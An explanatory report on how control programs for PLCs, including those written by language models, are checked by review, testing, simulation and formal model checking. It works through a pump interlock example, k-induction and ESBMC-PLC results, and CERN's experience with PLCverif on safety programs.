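# Verifying AI-Written Control and Safety Logic Before It Reaches Physical Systems

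## How control programs are written, checked and installed

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that repeatedly reads sensors, runs a control program and sets outputs such as motors and valves. PLCs run assembly lines, chemical plants and energy systems. The first one, the Modicon 084, went to General Motors to replace cabinets of hard-wired relays. PLCs range from small models with a few tens of inputs and outputs to large ones with thousands.

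Until recently, people wrote all the control programs. Most of them work for an integrator, the firm that programs, assembles and commissions a control system for the plant's owner. Language models now write some of this code, and an error in that code can make a tank overflow or start a machine while someone is reaching into it. Researchers have long checked control programs with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a program meets a precise statement of what it must do. Whether these techniques can catch the errors in AI-written programs depends a good deal on how a PLC works and on what the other checks already find.

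### The scan and a pump program

A PLC repeats one loop for as long as it has power, and each pass through the loop is called a scan. *ESBMC-PLC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026), a paper on a tool for verifying control programs, describes three steps in each scan: the controller reads all its inputs, runs the program once from the first line to the last, and then sends the results to the output hardware.

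The following program controls a pump that fills a tank. The symbol := assigns the value on its right to the variable on its left.

```
Run  := (Start OR Run) AND NOT Stop;
Pump := Run AND NOT HighLevel;
IF Manual THEN
    Pump := TRUE;
END_IF;
```

Start and Stop are push buttons, HighLevel is a sensor near the top of the tank, and Manual is a switch on the panel. The variable Run appears on both sides of the first line, so its new value depends on its value from the previous scan. This retained state keeps the pump going after the operator releases the Start button. The second line contains an interlock, a condition that blocks an action while it would be dangerous. Here, AND NOT HighLevel keeps the pump off while the tank is full.

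Six successive scans look like this, with 1 for TRUE and 0 for FALSE:

| Scan | Start | Stop | HighLevel | Manual | Run | Pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In scan 4 the tank is full and the pump runs. The second line still computes FALSE, but the manual-mode line comes later and overwrites the result before the hardware applies it. In scan 5 the operator presses Stop, and the pump keeps running. The manual-mode lines would have had no effect if the programmer had put them above the second line.

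The order of assignments within a scan can also cause less obvious errors. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a four-bit shift register, in which every bit should take its neighbour's old value. The language model GPT-4o wrote a version that updated the first bit, then copied that new value into the second bit, and so on, so one input filled all four bits in a single scan. The reference program works because it makes the same assignments in reverse order.

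Timers also carry state. An on-delay timer turns its output on once its input has been TRUE for a set time, and an off-delay timer keeps its output on for a set time after its input turns FALSE. Dantas and colleagues examine a small stairwell-light program that ships with a commercial PLC board, where a motion sensor starts a 20-second off-delay. The controller scans every 20 milliseconds, so one movement affects about 1,000 scans. The program also has two push buttons that should switch the light on and off by hand, but they never switch it on because one instruction sets the variable and the next reads the new value and clears it in the same scan.

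### The languages

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standardises PLC languages in IEC 61131-3. The current edition, IEC (2025), specifies one textual language, Structured Text (ST), which the pump program above uses, and two graphical ones, ladder diagram and function block diagram. It also specifies sequential function chart, a set of elements for organising a program into steps. The previous edition, IEC (2013), had a second textual language, Instruction List, which anyone who maintains older plants will still encounter.

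A ladder diagram looks like a relay circuit. Each line of logic is a rung between two vertical rails. Contacts on the rung test variables, and a coil at the right-hand end writes a variable. Contacts in series are combined with AND, and contacts in parallel with OR. The first line of the pump program becomes a rung with Start and Run contacts in parallel, followed by an inverted contact for Stop and a coil for Run. Maintenance electricians can read this without training in programming, which is one reason so many interlocks are written in ladder.

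Language models have mostly written ST, because it is text and resembles Pascal. *Recent Advances in PLC Programming Using Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models*, a review by Mező and Jacsó (2026), describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which models produced simple sequential function charts but struggled with ladder diagrams. The review also notes that the standard is not legally binding and that a program for one maker's PLC often will not run on another's. Siemens, for instance, calls its version of ST Structured Control Language (SCL). Models also have little correct code to learn from, because most working industrial code is unpublished.

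### Ordinary control and safety functions

The high-level interlock in the pump program protects the tank, but it is part of the ordinary control logic and runs on an ordinary PLC. A safety function is logic that brings a machine or process to a safe state when a hazard arises. Examples include an emergency stop, a light curtain in front of a press, and a burner shutdown. If an overflow could injure someone, the tank would have a second level sensor connected to a safety function that cuts power to the pump motor regardless of what the pump program does.

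Safety functions usually run on a separate controller, or in a partitioned part of one, that an outside body has certified for the purpose. One main reason is that an ordinary PLC can fail with an output stuck on, whereas a safety controller duplicates its computations, compares the results, tests its own circuits and switches its outputs off when it finds a fault. The other is that separate safety logic stays small and seldom changes. Engineers often change ordinary logic, and if the two shared a program, they would have to reassess the safety logic after every edit.

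Programming tools help keep safety signals separate from ordinary ones. CODESYS, a maker of PLC programming software, documents a separate data type, SAFEBOOL, for safety signals. It also warns against automatic restart after an emergency stop unless something else guarantees that releasing the button cannot set the machine moving. Without that guarantee, the machine could injure someone even if the restart logic had no programming errors.

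At least one AI product has the same boundary. According to the manual page *FactoryTalk Design Studio Copilot*, Rockwell Automation's assistant can explain safety-related code but cannot modify it. Ordinary interlocks like the one on the pump have no such protection. If a safety function backs up a faulty interlock, the fault need not cause an accident, but the plant then relies on its last line of defence more often than its designers assumed.

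### From written requirement to running machine

A project starts with a requirement in ordinary language. For the tank it might read: "Start runs the pump until Stop. The pump must not run while the tank is full. In manual mode the operator can run the pump from the panel." The third sentence does not mention a full tank, and a programmer who reads it as overriding the second will write the program above. Mező and Jacsó trace many errors in PLC software to inadequate specifications of this kind.

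Engineers write the code next, and much of it is reused from earlier projects. According to Schneider Electric's blog post *Engineering at Scale* (2025), up to 80 percent of a machine's program stays the same from one project to the next for many machine builders, and engineers spend most of their time working out what existing code does.

The compiler then rejects misspelt variables, broken syntax and values of the wrong type. It accepts the pump program, and would do so wherever the manual-mode lines were placed.

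In a review, a second engineer reads the code against the requirement. A good reviewer may well ask what manual mode should do when the tank is full, which compilers don't check. Reviewers are worse at catching effects that depend on order and history. For example, as Dantas and colleagues remark, nothing in the drawing of the stairwell program shows that its buttons do not work.

Some projects add a formal check at this point. An engineer states a property, a precise claim such as "Pump and HighLevel are never TRUE together", and a model checker examines every possible behaviour of a model of the program. For the pump, it would return a one-scan counterexample in which HighLevel and Manual are both TRUE.

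Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. It finds the manual-mode error only if somebody thinks of switching to manual with the tank full. Chen and colleagues compare programs with a reference after every scan, but they note that even then a pass means only that the two agree on a finite set of scenarios, and doesn't prove that the program is correct or physically safe.

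A simulation adds a model of the plant, meaning the equipment and material that the program controls. In a software-in-the-loop test, the program runs on a desktop computer against a model of the tank; in a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real controller exchanges signals with the model. Either test can expose faults that are hard to find in the code alone. For example, if someone deletes the manual-mode lines, the pump always follows its interlock. But when water reaches the sensor, ripples switch HighLevel on and off several times a second, and the pump motor starts and stops with them until it overheats. The simulation shows this problem only if its model of the tank includes ripples. The usual fix is a timer, or a second, lower sensor that must clear before the pump restarts.

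Factory acceptance comes next, at the integrator's workshop, where the owner's staff work through an agreed test procedure on the finished control cabinet before it ships. Many of them are seeing the system run for the first time, and misunderstandings about the requirement tend to surface here. Site acceptance repeats much of this after installation, with real wiring, sensors and motors. It catches swapped cables, pumps that turn backwards and signals that mean the opposite of what the programmer assumed. Stop buttons are a common example of the last problem. Electricians often wire them so that the input is TRUE while nobody presses the button, because a broken wire then has the same effect as a press. With that wiring, the first line of the pump program would never let the pump start.

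Faults get more expensive to fix at each step, and some tests, such as overfilling a tank of solvent, are too dangerous to perform on the real plant. The program also keeps changing for years after site acceptance, and small edits seldom go through the whole sequence.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a program meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether a plant that followed the specification would do what its owner needs and harm nobody.

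Compilers, model checkers and most tests belong to verification. They check a program against stated rules or requirements, but not whether those are right. The program that switches the pump on and off with every ripple passes verification against "the pump must not run while the tank is full". Such a program is called verified-but-wrong logic because it satisfies every property somebody checked and still does the wrong thing in the plant. A stuck sensor can also make a verified program do the wrong thing, because the property is about the variable HighLevel, which can stay FALSE while the water rises past the sensor.

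Validation needs people who know the plant, as well as simulations and on-site trials. It may lead to a change in the specification instead of the program. For example, maintenance staff may have a sound reason to run the pump briefly while the tank is full, such as when the drain is open, and a property that forbids this is too strict.

### Language models in the programming tools

Language models entered this work quickly. In an early study that Mező and Jacsó review, Koziolek and colleagues wrote 100 prompts for ten kinds of task and found that GPT-4 could produce syntactically correct ST. Siemens and Microsoft presented the idea of an assistant at the Hannover trade fair in 2023, and Siemens (2024) then announced its Industrial Copilot, which generated SCL code. Rockwell Automation followed in 2024 and Schneider Electric in 2025, both in partnership with Microsoft.

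The first products suggested code for an engineer to paste in. Some newer ones carry out whole tasks. After pilots with more than 100 companies, Siemens launched the Eigen Engineering Agent in April 2026 for the more than 600,000 users of its programming software, TIA Portal (Siemens, 2026). According to Siemens' product page, *Eigen Engineering Agent*, it generates SCL, ladder and test logic and repairs compile errors. Rockwell's assistant also writes ladder and ST. Beckhoff's *TwinCAT CoAgent* suggests ST from a plain-language description, and Automation World's *Beckhoff's TwinCAT CoAgent and MX-System Tackle Industry Workforce Challenges* reports that it can use models from OpenAI or Anthropic or local ones. Schneider's assistant generates and explains code and writes test code, according to Schneider Electric's *EcoStruxure Automation Expert AI Assistant, User Guide* (2025).

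More AI agents that write PLC code are in development. Bosch Rexroth, which makes drives and controls, plans one that will also configure machine axes, according to the German engineering press (*Bosch Rexroth*, 2026). On 3 December 2026 Rockwell and the chip maker NVIDIA demonstrated one that runs on local hardware, so that plant data stays on site. Its platform, FactoryTalk Conductor, should go on sale in early 2027. EconoTimes' *Rockwell and NVIDIA Demonstrate Offline AI Agent for Local PLC Code* (2026) notes that the companies gave no results for code quality or safety validation.

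The makers describe the checking differently. At Beckhoff, specialists review and approve every AI-generated result. Schneider's blog post calls for "oversight over automation", with human experts correcting the output. Siemens also expects engineers to review, but adds that the agent "validates its own work through multi-step reasoning and self-correction". In engineering terms, this self-checking is verification at best, not validation, because the agent has no independent knowledge of what the plant needs. If a tool writes both the program and its tests, the same misreading of the requirement can also end up in both, and the tests will then pass despite the error.

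Human review is limited by the shortage of skilled automation engineers. *Engineering Copilot TIA* (Isoketo, 2026), a set of Siemens slides, advertises code, tests and documentation "within seconds" and lists relief from that shortage among the benefits. But reviewing control code requires those same engineers, and faster generation gives them more of it to read.

### The kinds of evidence

Evidence on whether checking catches errors in AI-written control code comes from several sources. Theory establishes what a model checker can and cannot prove about a program, whoever wrote it. Case reports describe what formal checks found in programs written by human engineers, including some already in service. Benchmarks test AI-written code in one of three ways: by checking it against formal properties, by running it and examining its outputs scan by scan, or by running it against a simulated plant.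 Other studies examine specifications and how people and models get them wrong. Accident investigations and firms' own accounts cover real plants, though the firms often have something to sell. Standards, product rules and liability law determine what a maker or integrator must show before use and who pays when the logic causes harm.

These sources do not all agree. The benchmark scores also go out of date quickly, because each covers one model at one date, and newer models have overtaken most of those that researchers have tested on control code.

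## Theory: what model checking can prove about a control program

A model checker either proves a property or returns a counterexample, which is a sequence of inputs and states that breaks the property. Tests cannot cover every behaviour, even for the small pump program. Its four Boolean inputs give 16 combinations per scan, so there are 16¹⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible sequences of ten scans. A test rig running a thousand sequences per second would take about 35 years to run them all.

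### The program as a loop

A model checker needs the program in a form that includes the scan and the inputs. Dantas and colleagues describe one such form for ESBMC-PLC, which adds ladder diagrams to the languages that the model checker ESBMC can read. In simplified notation, the pump program becomes:

```
Run := FALSE;
WHILE TRUE DO
    Start, Stop, HighLevel, Manual := ANY;
    Run  := (Start OR Run) AND NOT Stop;
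    Pump := Run AND NOT HighLevel;
    IF Manual THEN
        Pump := TRUE;
    END_IF;
    ASSERT NOT (Pump AND HighLevel);
END_WHILE;
```

The word ANY makes the inputs free, so in every scan the checker considers all 16 combinations, including unlikely ones such as Start and Stop pressed together. A proof therefore holds for anything the operators and sensors might do, and it needs no assumptions about the plant. However, some counterexamples could never happen in the real plant. Adding a plant model removes these, but the proof then depends on that model being accurate.

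The ASSERT line is a monitor, code that checks the property without affecting the outputs. It comes at the end of the scan because the motor receives only the value that Pump holds at that point.

Only Run carries over from one scan to the next, and it has two values, so the checker needs to examine only 2 × 16 = 32 different scans instead of a trillion sequences. The eight scans in which HighLevel and Manual are both TRUE break the property. The shortest counterexample is a single scan in which the tank is full, the switch is on manual and nobody presses a button.

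Moving the interlock to the last line repairs the program:

```
Run  := (Start OR Run) AND NOT Stop;
Pump := Run OR Manual;
Pump := Pump AND NOT HighLevel;
```

Now Pump can be TRUE at the end of a scan only if HighLevel is FALSE, whatever happened before. The checker can prove this property for any number of scans.

The proof covers only that property. If an engineer also requires that the pump never runs while someone presses Stop, the checker returns a new counterexample in which Stop and Manual are both TRUE and the tank is not full. Whether this is a fault depends on what the owner wants manual mode to do.

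### Kinds of property

ESBMC-PLC accepts five kinds of property. The table gives the three most common ones, along with reachability and with liveness, which it does not support. (The fifth kind, absence, is an invariant turned around: it names a condition that must never hold.)

| Kind | Example | Check after each scan | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Pump and HighLevel are never TRUE together | The expression is TRUE | A run to a scan where it is FALSE |
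| Mutual exclusion | At most one of three pumps runs | No two of the variables are TRUE | A run to a scan where two are TRUE |
| Bounded response | If Start is TRUE, Pump follows within 2 scans | A counter has not passed 2 | A run in which Start waits too long |
| Reachability | The pump can run at all | Whether Pump is TRUE | None: a run that gets there is the desired result |
| Liveness | After Start, the pump eventually runs | No single scan can settle it | An endless run in which the pump stays off |

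Small differences in wording can change what a property allows. "At most one of three pumps runs" forbids any two from running together, while "the three pumps never all run together" allows two. For a bounded response, the monitor adds one to its counter in every scan where the trigger is TRUE and the response is missing, and otherwise resets the counter to zero. If an operator taps Start for a single scan and gets no water, this does not violate the two-scan property in the table, because the counter only reaches one.

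Invariants, mutual exclusion and bounded response are all safety properties, which in this field means properties that a finite run can break, whether or not they concern danger. A liveness property requires something to happen eventually, so no finite run can break it. *K-ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) gives the example of a traffic-light controller that gets stuck in its north–south phase. It passes its safety check because it never shows green in both directions at once, but the east–west traffic waits for ever.

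Some other checkers handle liveness, including nuXmv, which engineers can use through the verification platform PLCverif. However, free inputs can make a liveness property fail. The pump program fails "after Start, the pump eventually runs" because HighLevel may stay TRUE forever, and ruling that out requires an assumption about the plant. The property would also hold if the pump took a year to start, so a bounded response property, which sets a time limit, is often more useful.

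A safety property can also hold trivially, because the situation it guards against can never arise. For example, a program that never switches the pump on satisfies the interlock property. ESBMC-PLC looks for such cases by checking whether the situation each property guards against is possible. Dantas and colleagues found two such properties among 207, one of them about a second pump that its program never ran.

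### Bounded checks and proofs for all scans

Let a state *s* be the values of all variables at the end of a scan. Write I(*s*) if *s* can be the state after the first scan, T(*s*, *s′*) if one more scan can lead from *s* to *s′*, and P(*s*) if the property holds in *s*. For the original pump program, T consists of two equations:

```
Run′  = (Start′ OR Run) AND NOT Stop′
Pump′ = Manual′ OR (Run′ AND NOT HighLevel′)
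```

No equation fixes the new inputs, which is what makes them free. Bounded model checking looks for a violation in the first *k* scans by giving a solver this formula, where ∧ means AND, ∨ means OR and ¬ means NOT:

```
I(s₁) ∧ T(s₁,s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁,sₖ) ∧ (¬P(s₁) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(sₖ))
```

Any assignment of values that makes the formula true is a counterexample. If there is none, the property holds for the first *k* scans. The technique dates from 1999. It was developed for systems with too many states to explore completely, according to *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of that tool's history by Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior.

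The formula does not describe scan *k* + 1. Gadelha, Cordeiro and Nicole (2017), in *Counterexample-Guided k-Induction for Fast Bug Detection*, point out that a bounded check proves correctness only if the bound is large enough to reach every state of the program, which is often impractical. In one program from the ESBMC-PLC tests, two counters that should agree first disagree in scan 47, so a check of 46 scans would miss the error.

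A method called k-induction closes this gap. Its base case is the formula above. Its inductive step is a second formula:

```
P(s₁) ∧ T(s₁,s₂) ∧ P(s₂) ∧ … ∧ P(sₖ) ∧ T(sₖ,sₖ₊₁) ∧ ¬P(sₖ₊₁)
```

This formula omits I, so *s₁* can be any state. If the solver finds no assignment, then whenever the property holds for *k* scans in a row, it also holds in the next one. The base case establishes the property for scans 1 to *k*, and applying the step repeatedly extends it to scan *k* + 1, *k* + 2, and so on. *Formalizing the Soundness of the Encoding Methods of SAT-based Model Checking* (2020) formally proves that this reasoning is valid for every number of steps.

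For the repaired pump program, *k* = 1 is enough. The last line sets Pump′ = (Run′ OR Manual′) AND NOT HighLevel′. A violation requires Pump′ and HighLevel′ to both be TRUE, which this equation rules out from any starting state.

An assignment that satisfies the inductive step does not refute the property, because the program may be unable to reach the state *s₁*. The usual response is to increase *k*, since a longer run of good scans excludes more of these unreachable starting states. But according to *Software Verification with PDR* (2019), safety properties of software often fail the inductive step for every value of *k*, which leaves neither a proof nor a counterexample.

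### The stairwell light

Dantas and colleagues began by checking the stairwell program from the previous section, which has a 20-second off-delay, against a property that an engineer might well write first: the light is on only while the sensor detects someone or the push buttons have switched it on. ESBMC-PLC refuted this with a two-scan counterexample. In scan 1 the sensor is TRUE and the light comes on. In scan 2 the sensor is FALSE and the light is still on.

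This is how a stairwell light should behave, so the error was in the property rather than the program. *Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software* (2022) notes that a discrepancy can mean either a bug in the program or an incomplete or incorrect specification. Someone who knows the plant has to decide which it is.

It is more useful to check how long the light can stay on after the last movement. With a fixed scan of 20 milliseconds and timer settings of 200 milliseconds to 2 seconds, instead of 20 seconds, the longest time was exactly the timer setting. When scans could last anywhere from 15 to 25 milliseconds, the longest time was the timer setting plus the longest scan minus one millisecond, so with a 100-millisecond setting the light could stay on for up to 124 milliseconds.

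The same counterexample contains evidence of the real fault, which is that the push buttons never switch the light on. Both buttons go from FALSE to TRUE in scan 1, yet the variable they should toggle is still FALSE when the scan ends. ESBMC-PLC had also warned about the two conflicting instructions that cause this. No property required the buttons to work, so proving the properties alone would have left the fault in place.

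### How well the method works on test programs

Dantas and colleagues evaluated ESBMC-PLC in October 2026 on 241 ladder programs, each with properties and an expected verdict. The tool gave no wrong verdicts. It proved 127 programs safe, found violations in 90 and rejected 17 that used unsupported constructs. It reported another seven as safe even though their arithmetic can overflow. A separate overflow check caught these seven, and the researchers did not count them as correct.

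The researchers wrote 217 of the 241 programs themselves, and they corrected one program's expected verdict after an earlier run of the tool. That program, a textbook interlock between the forward and reverse directions of a motor, had originally been labelled faulty. It is safe on a PLC because the second rung reads the first coil after the first rung has written it. ESBMC, which instead checked C code generated by the open-source compiler MATIEC, also found the program safe.

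The C route found 82 of 83 violations but proved only 2 of the 127 safe programs. The cause was a flag that MATIEC's code attaches to each variable and that can force the variable's value. The inductive step may start from a state in which some flag is set, although these programs never set one. After the researchers added the missing facts by hand, chiefly that no variable is forced, the C route proved 117 of the 125 programs on which it had been inconclusive. An inconclusive result is therefore weak evidence of a fault, since it may reflect how the tool represents the program.

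Stronger support for the verdicts comes from a comparison with PLCverif, which CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, developed and uses on its own control programs. PLCverif, run with the model checker NuSMV, uses a different translation and proof engine from ESBMC-PLC, and the two tools agreed on all 207 programs.

The researchers also collected 413 ladder programs from public GitHub repositories, mostly teaching and hobby projects. ESBMC-PLC accepted 115 of them, or 28 percent. These programs came without properties to check, so the researchers could test only the translation, which matched MATIEC's on all 104 programs where the comparison ran. Half of those 104 have six or fewer contacts, coils and blocks. So the tool's verdicts look reliable on small ladder programs, but these results don't show whether they are reliable on large industrial ones.

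### Errors in the translation

A model checker proves properties of a model translated from the control program. If the translation is wrong, a property can be correctly proved for the model and still be false for the program.

This happened with the stairwell light. In July 2026, Dantas and colleagues reported that an earlier build of their tool had passed the program as safe against the same property that the October version refuted. The earlier build could not model timers in graphical diagrams, so it skipped the timer, and the light never came on in its analysis. With a traffic-light program in a different file format, it raised a false alarm. It let the timers' outputs take any value and reported a conflict in which all four phases were active at once, which real timers cannot produce. The researchers found these faults by running 13 programs through an independent, executable definition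 of ladder diagram. The results matched the tool's on ten programs, and the tool was wrong on the other three.

The October version is designed to refuse constructs it can't model exactly, which is why it accepts so few public programs. Dantas and colleagues also prove on paper that, under eight stated conditions, one pass through the loop has the same effect as one scan of the ladder program.

The third defence is translation validation, which checks the result of each translation instead of trusting the translator. A solver searches for inputs and a starting state from which one scan of the model and one scan of MATIEC's C code produce different results. The researchers then repeat the search with one output deliberately inverted, to check that it can detect a difference. Of 229 programs, 210 matched and 13 differed, in each of the 13 cases because the translation ignored a signal that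 enables or disables user-written blocks. The comparison covers only one scan, with timers and counters in their initial states, so it can miss an error that appears later. It also misses any mistake that the translator shares with MATIEC.

### Timers

A model can count a timer's delay in scans, but real timers run in milliseconds and real scans vary in length. ESBMC-PLC's timing mode therefore gives each scan a free duration *d* from a range that the engineer chooses, and a running timer's elapsed time ET grows towards its preset PT:

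```
ET′ = min(ET + d, PT)
```

A deadline proved this way holds only while scans stay within the range. When the researchers ran MATIEC's timers with a single scan of 40 milliseconds instead of the expected 10, a response time with a proved limit of 50 milliseconds rose to 80. In another test, each timer read the clock separately instead of sharing one reading per scan, and a limit of 70 milliseconds rose to 90.

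Timers also make the search longer, because little changes from one scan to the next while a delay runs. For a two-second deadline and fixed 10-millisecond scans, a bounded check had to cover 201 scans and took 32 seconds. When scan times varied from 10 to 30 milliseconds, a bounded check had reached only nine scans when it timed out after five minutes.

Induction works much better when it is given extra facts, for example that a timer's elapsed time never exceeds its preset. With these, ESBMC-PLC proved exact deadlines for single timers with presets of up to 20 seconds, each in under 0.2 seconds. It cannot yet generate the facts needed for two timers in series or for the stairwell light.

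### State explosion

Each Boolean that a program remembers can double its number of states, and a 16-bit timer value can multiply that number by 65,536. Two such timers allow about 4.3 billion combinations. This growth is called state explosion. *Combining closed-loop test generation and execution by means of model checking* (2019) describes how it causes checkers that store each state separately to run out of time, and sometimes memory.

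Solvers avoid much of the problem by handling many states at once. Dantas and colleagues note that a single query can cover all 65,536 values of a timer. A tool can also drop variables that don't affect the property being checked, such as those that only drive a display.

These methods help, but *PLCverif* (2022), a status report on CERN's platform, still lists state explosion as a main obstacle to wider use, because many real PLC programs are too complex. It is also hard to predict which tool can handle a given program. In June 2026 Dantas and colleagues reported that nuXmv, using a method that stores sets of states as decision diagrams, failed to finish checking some programs with timers within two minutes. In their October comparison, NuSMV needed at most two seconds for each of the 207 programs, though only ten contained timers.

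### Properties that depend on history

The interlock on the repaired pump is easy to prove because any single scan enforces it. Other properties hold only because of what happened in earlier scans. In the stairwell program, for example, the toggle variable is FALSE at the end of every scan. But if it were TRUE at the start of a scan and nobody pressed a button, it would stay TRUE, so a proof has to use the fact that it was FALSE at the end of the previous scan.

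Ordinary k-induction can use that fact, since its inductive step assumes the property for the preceding scans. ESBMC's current version cannot, because a fix for an earlier bug made it also check the property in the first scan of the step, which starts from an arbitrary state. It therefore proves only properties that any single scan preserves from any state, including those of all 127 programs it proved safe in the evaluation.

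Dantas and colleagues measured the effect with two families of test programs. One passes an input through two identical chains of memory cells, and the other has two counters count the same pulses up to the same preset. In both families, the two outputs must agree. ESBMC-PLC found every fault the researchers planted, but did not prove any of the correct versions correct.

Ordinary k-induction also fails on the counters. Suppose the preset is 6 and the counts are 3 and 5. Both outputs are FALSE, and they stay FALSE until a pulse arrives. That pulse takes one counter to 6, and the outputs differ. The real program never has unequal counts, but k-induction can't rule them out for any k, because the outputs can agree for any number of scans before the pulse. The proof needs an additional invariant, that the two counts are always equal, which a person or a tool has to supply.

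NuSMV proved all the correct versions in both families, in 16 seconds or less. It computes which states the program can reach, so it excludes impossible starting states. For programs that work through a sequence of steps, the choice of method can therefore determine whether a proof is found.

### From the source to the device

A property proved for source code can still fail on the controller that runs it. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC-Arduino*, examined a tank alarm that receives the water level as a number from 0 to 1,023, converts it to a percentage and should sound at 80 percent or above. With 32-bit arithmetic, the model checker ESBMC proved that the alarm always sounds when it should. With the 16-bit arithmetic of a small board, it found that the alarm stays silent at a reading of 898, or about 88 percent. The program first multiplies 898 by 100 to get 89,800. A signed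 16-bit integer can hold at most 32,767, so the result wraps around to 24,264, and the program calculates a level of 23 percent.

When inputs could take any value, the tool reported 54 such overflows across 123 public programs, all of them false alarms. A typical one involved subtracting 5 from a sensor reading of −32,764, which no sensor on these boards can deliver. After the researchers limited each integer input to the range from 0 to 1,023, all 54 alarms disappeared, but the tool still did not prove those programs safe. Its results were inconclusive for them and for 37 others, which left 32 of the 123 with a proof. The limits are also assumptions, so a proof that relies on them may be wrong if an input really comes from a network or a higher-resolution sensor.

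Dantas and colleagues found no genuine overflow in the public programs, most of which use Boolean logic, timers and small numbers. Overflow is a greater concern in plants that convert many analogue measurements on small controllers.

Compilers add another risk, because a proof about the source code would not reveal their bugs. *K-ST* (2022) presents a definition of Structured Text that can itself run programs, so it can be compared with a real PLC system. The comparison exposed several bugs in the open-source OpenPLC, including a crash on programs whose first statement began with a name such as VAR0. A compiler error that changes a program's behaviour would be less obvious than a crash.

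### Why the author does not matter

A checker builds I and T from the code and P from the specification, and the same three inputs give the same verdict whether an engineer or a language model wrote the program. Chen and colleagues write that PLC verification techniques "analyze a given program against properties or formal semantics". A skipped timer or a 16-bit overflow likewise invalidates a proof regardless of who wrote the code.

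Who wrote the code can still matter outside the proof itself. Language models may make different mistakes from engineers, or more often use constructs that the tool rejects, but only measurements on AI-written code can show whether they do. The result also depends heavily on the properties being checked, whoever wrote the code.

Dantas and colleagues tested this by making 60 small changes to two benchmark programs, such as reversing a contact, dropping a condition or swapping an on-delay timer for an off-delay one. The changes were meant to imitate translation errors, but a programmer or a language model could make the same mistakes. Forty of them altered the program's behaviour, and the properties supplied with the programs caught 11 of those, or 27 percent. In a second set of programs, properties written specifically to observe the parts under test caught 32 of 73, or 44 percent. The missed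 faults either affected variables that no property mentioned or kept an output off when the properties only forbade it to be on.

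## Case reports: formal checks on programs written by engineers

A few organisations have used model checking on their own control programs for years and have published what they found. Most of the detailed reports come from CERN. These reports are a better guide to what formal checks find in a working plant than small test programs with planted faults. Engineers wrote all of the programs, so the results can serve as a baseline for AI-written ones.

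### How PLCverif works

CERN uses PLCs to run cooling, vacuum and cryogenic systems and to keep people away from particle beams. Its engineers first considered checking these programs formally in 2012, and a prototype of the PLCverif tool followed about two years later. Darvas, Blanco and Molnár's *PLCverif Re-engineered* describes the version they rebuilt from scratch between 2017 and 2019, which has been open source since 2020. It is meant for automation engineers who don't know temporal logic, the notation most model checkers use for the properties they check.

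PLCverif parses the program and translates it into a graph whose arrows carry conditions and assignments. The engineer can start the analysis at a single block to keep the graph small. PLCverif reads Siemens' languages, but not every instruction in them. According to the status report *PLCverif*, on Siemens' newer controllers the tool covered 55 percent of Statement List, a low-level text language, and 25 percent of SCL, which was enough for most of what CERN's programs do.

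Next, the engineer states a requirement, either as an assertion or by filling in a pattern. An assertion is a special comment in the code, such as `//#ASSERT NOT (Pump AND HighLevel)`. A pattern is an English sentence with gaps. For the pump, the engineer would enter only HighLevel and NOT Pump to get "If HighLevel is true at the end of a scan, NOT Pump is true at the end of the same scan", and the tool would supply the corresponding formula. Newer versions also accept structured English from FRET, a NASA tool.

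PLCverif then removes the parts of the model that cannot affect that requirement. *Practice-Oriented Formal Methods to Support the Software Development of Industrial Control Systems* (Darvas, 2017) reports the effect on OnOff, a library block that CERN's programs use for two-state equipment such as valves and heaters. The full model had 259 variables and about 4 × 10²⁴² possible states, and the check ran out of memory. The reduced model had 28 variables and fewer than a billion states, and the whole run took 0.9 seconds.

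An existing model checker does the search, and the engineer can choose NuSMV, nuXmv, Theta or CBMC. CBMC is often fast, but it does only bounded checks. The engineer then gets a report with the verdict and, if the property failed, a counterexample that uses the program's own variables. Newer versions can also export the counterexample for replay in a simulator or on a real PLC.

Repeating a check takes little effort once somebody has written the requirements. CERN set up a server that reran every stored check whenever a developer changed a library block, and e-mailed the developers if anything failed.

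### Safety programs at CERN

CERN tests superconducting magnets at 1.8 kelvins, with currents of up to 14,000 amperes, before putting them into service. A safety PLC allows a test only if the vacuum, the cooling and other supporting systems are ready. Its program, written in Statement List, has about 9,500 statements. The client supplied the specification as a table, and Darvas, who was developing PLCverif at the time, turned it into 24 formal requirements with help from the programmers. Some of these were hard to express even with patterns, because they involved up to 50 variables.

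Checking all 24 took 43 minutes of computing. Whenever a check failed, the team found the cause, fixed it and started again with the new version. They found 12 problems this way, all before testing on site. Four were ambiguities or contradictions in the client's specification that the programmers had overlooked and Darvas discovered when formalising it. The other eight were faults in the program. Three could have been dangerous, for instance by allowing a magnet test that the controller should have blocked. Three could have caused unexpected but not dangerous behaviour, and two were a mixture.

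Darvas also concluded that the usual testing could have found four of the eight faults. The other four were practically impossible to find this way, because setting up a single scenario on site can take hours and engineers therefore test only the main functions. Darvas seems to have judged this after the fact, rather than through a trial in which testers looked for the faults.

CERN later built a test facility for magnets from the GSI Helmholtz Centre, a German accelerator laboratory. Its safety program was about as long, at roughly 10,000 lines. Darvas and colleagues checked 163 assertions in about four hours, using three model checkers because each did best on different requirements. They attribute 17 problems, some of them critical, directly or indirectly to the formal work, including problems found in code reviews that it led to.

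The access-control program for the Super Proton Synchrotron, one of CERN's accelerators, was harder to check. The same program runs in 16 access zones with different settings, so a safety property must hold for every setting. According to *Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software*, the specification contained 106 formulas for 29 program blocks. For one block of about 700 lines, PLCverif proved 16 properties in 41 seconds, although the inputs and settings allow about 10⁵⁵⁵ combinations. Other blocks had many more inputs and ran into state explosion. The engineers also checked the blocks one at a time, which is weaker than a proof about the whole program because two correct blocks can still interact badly.

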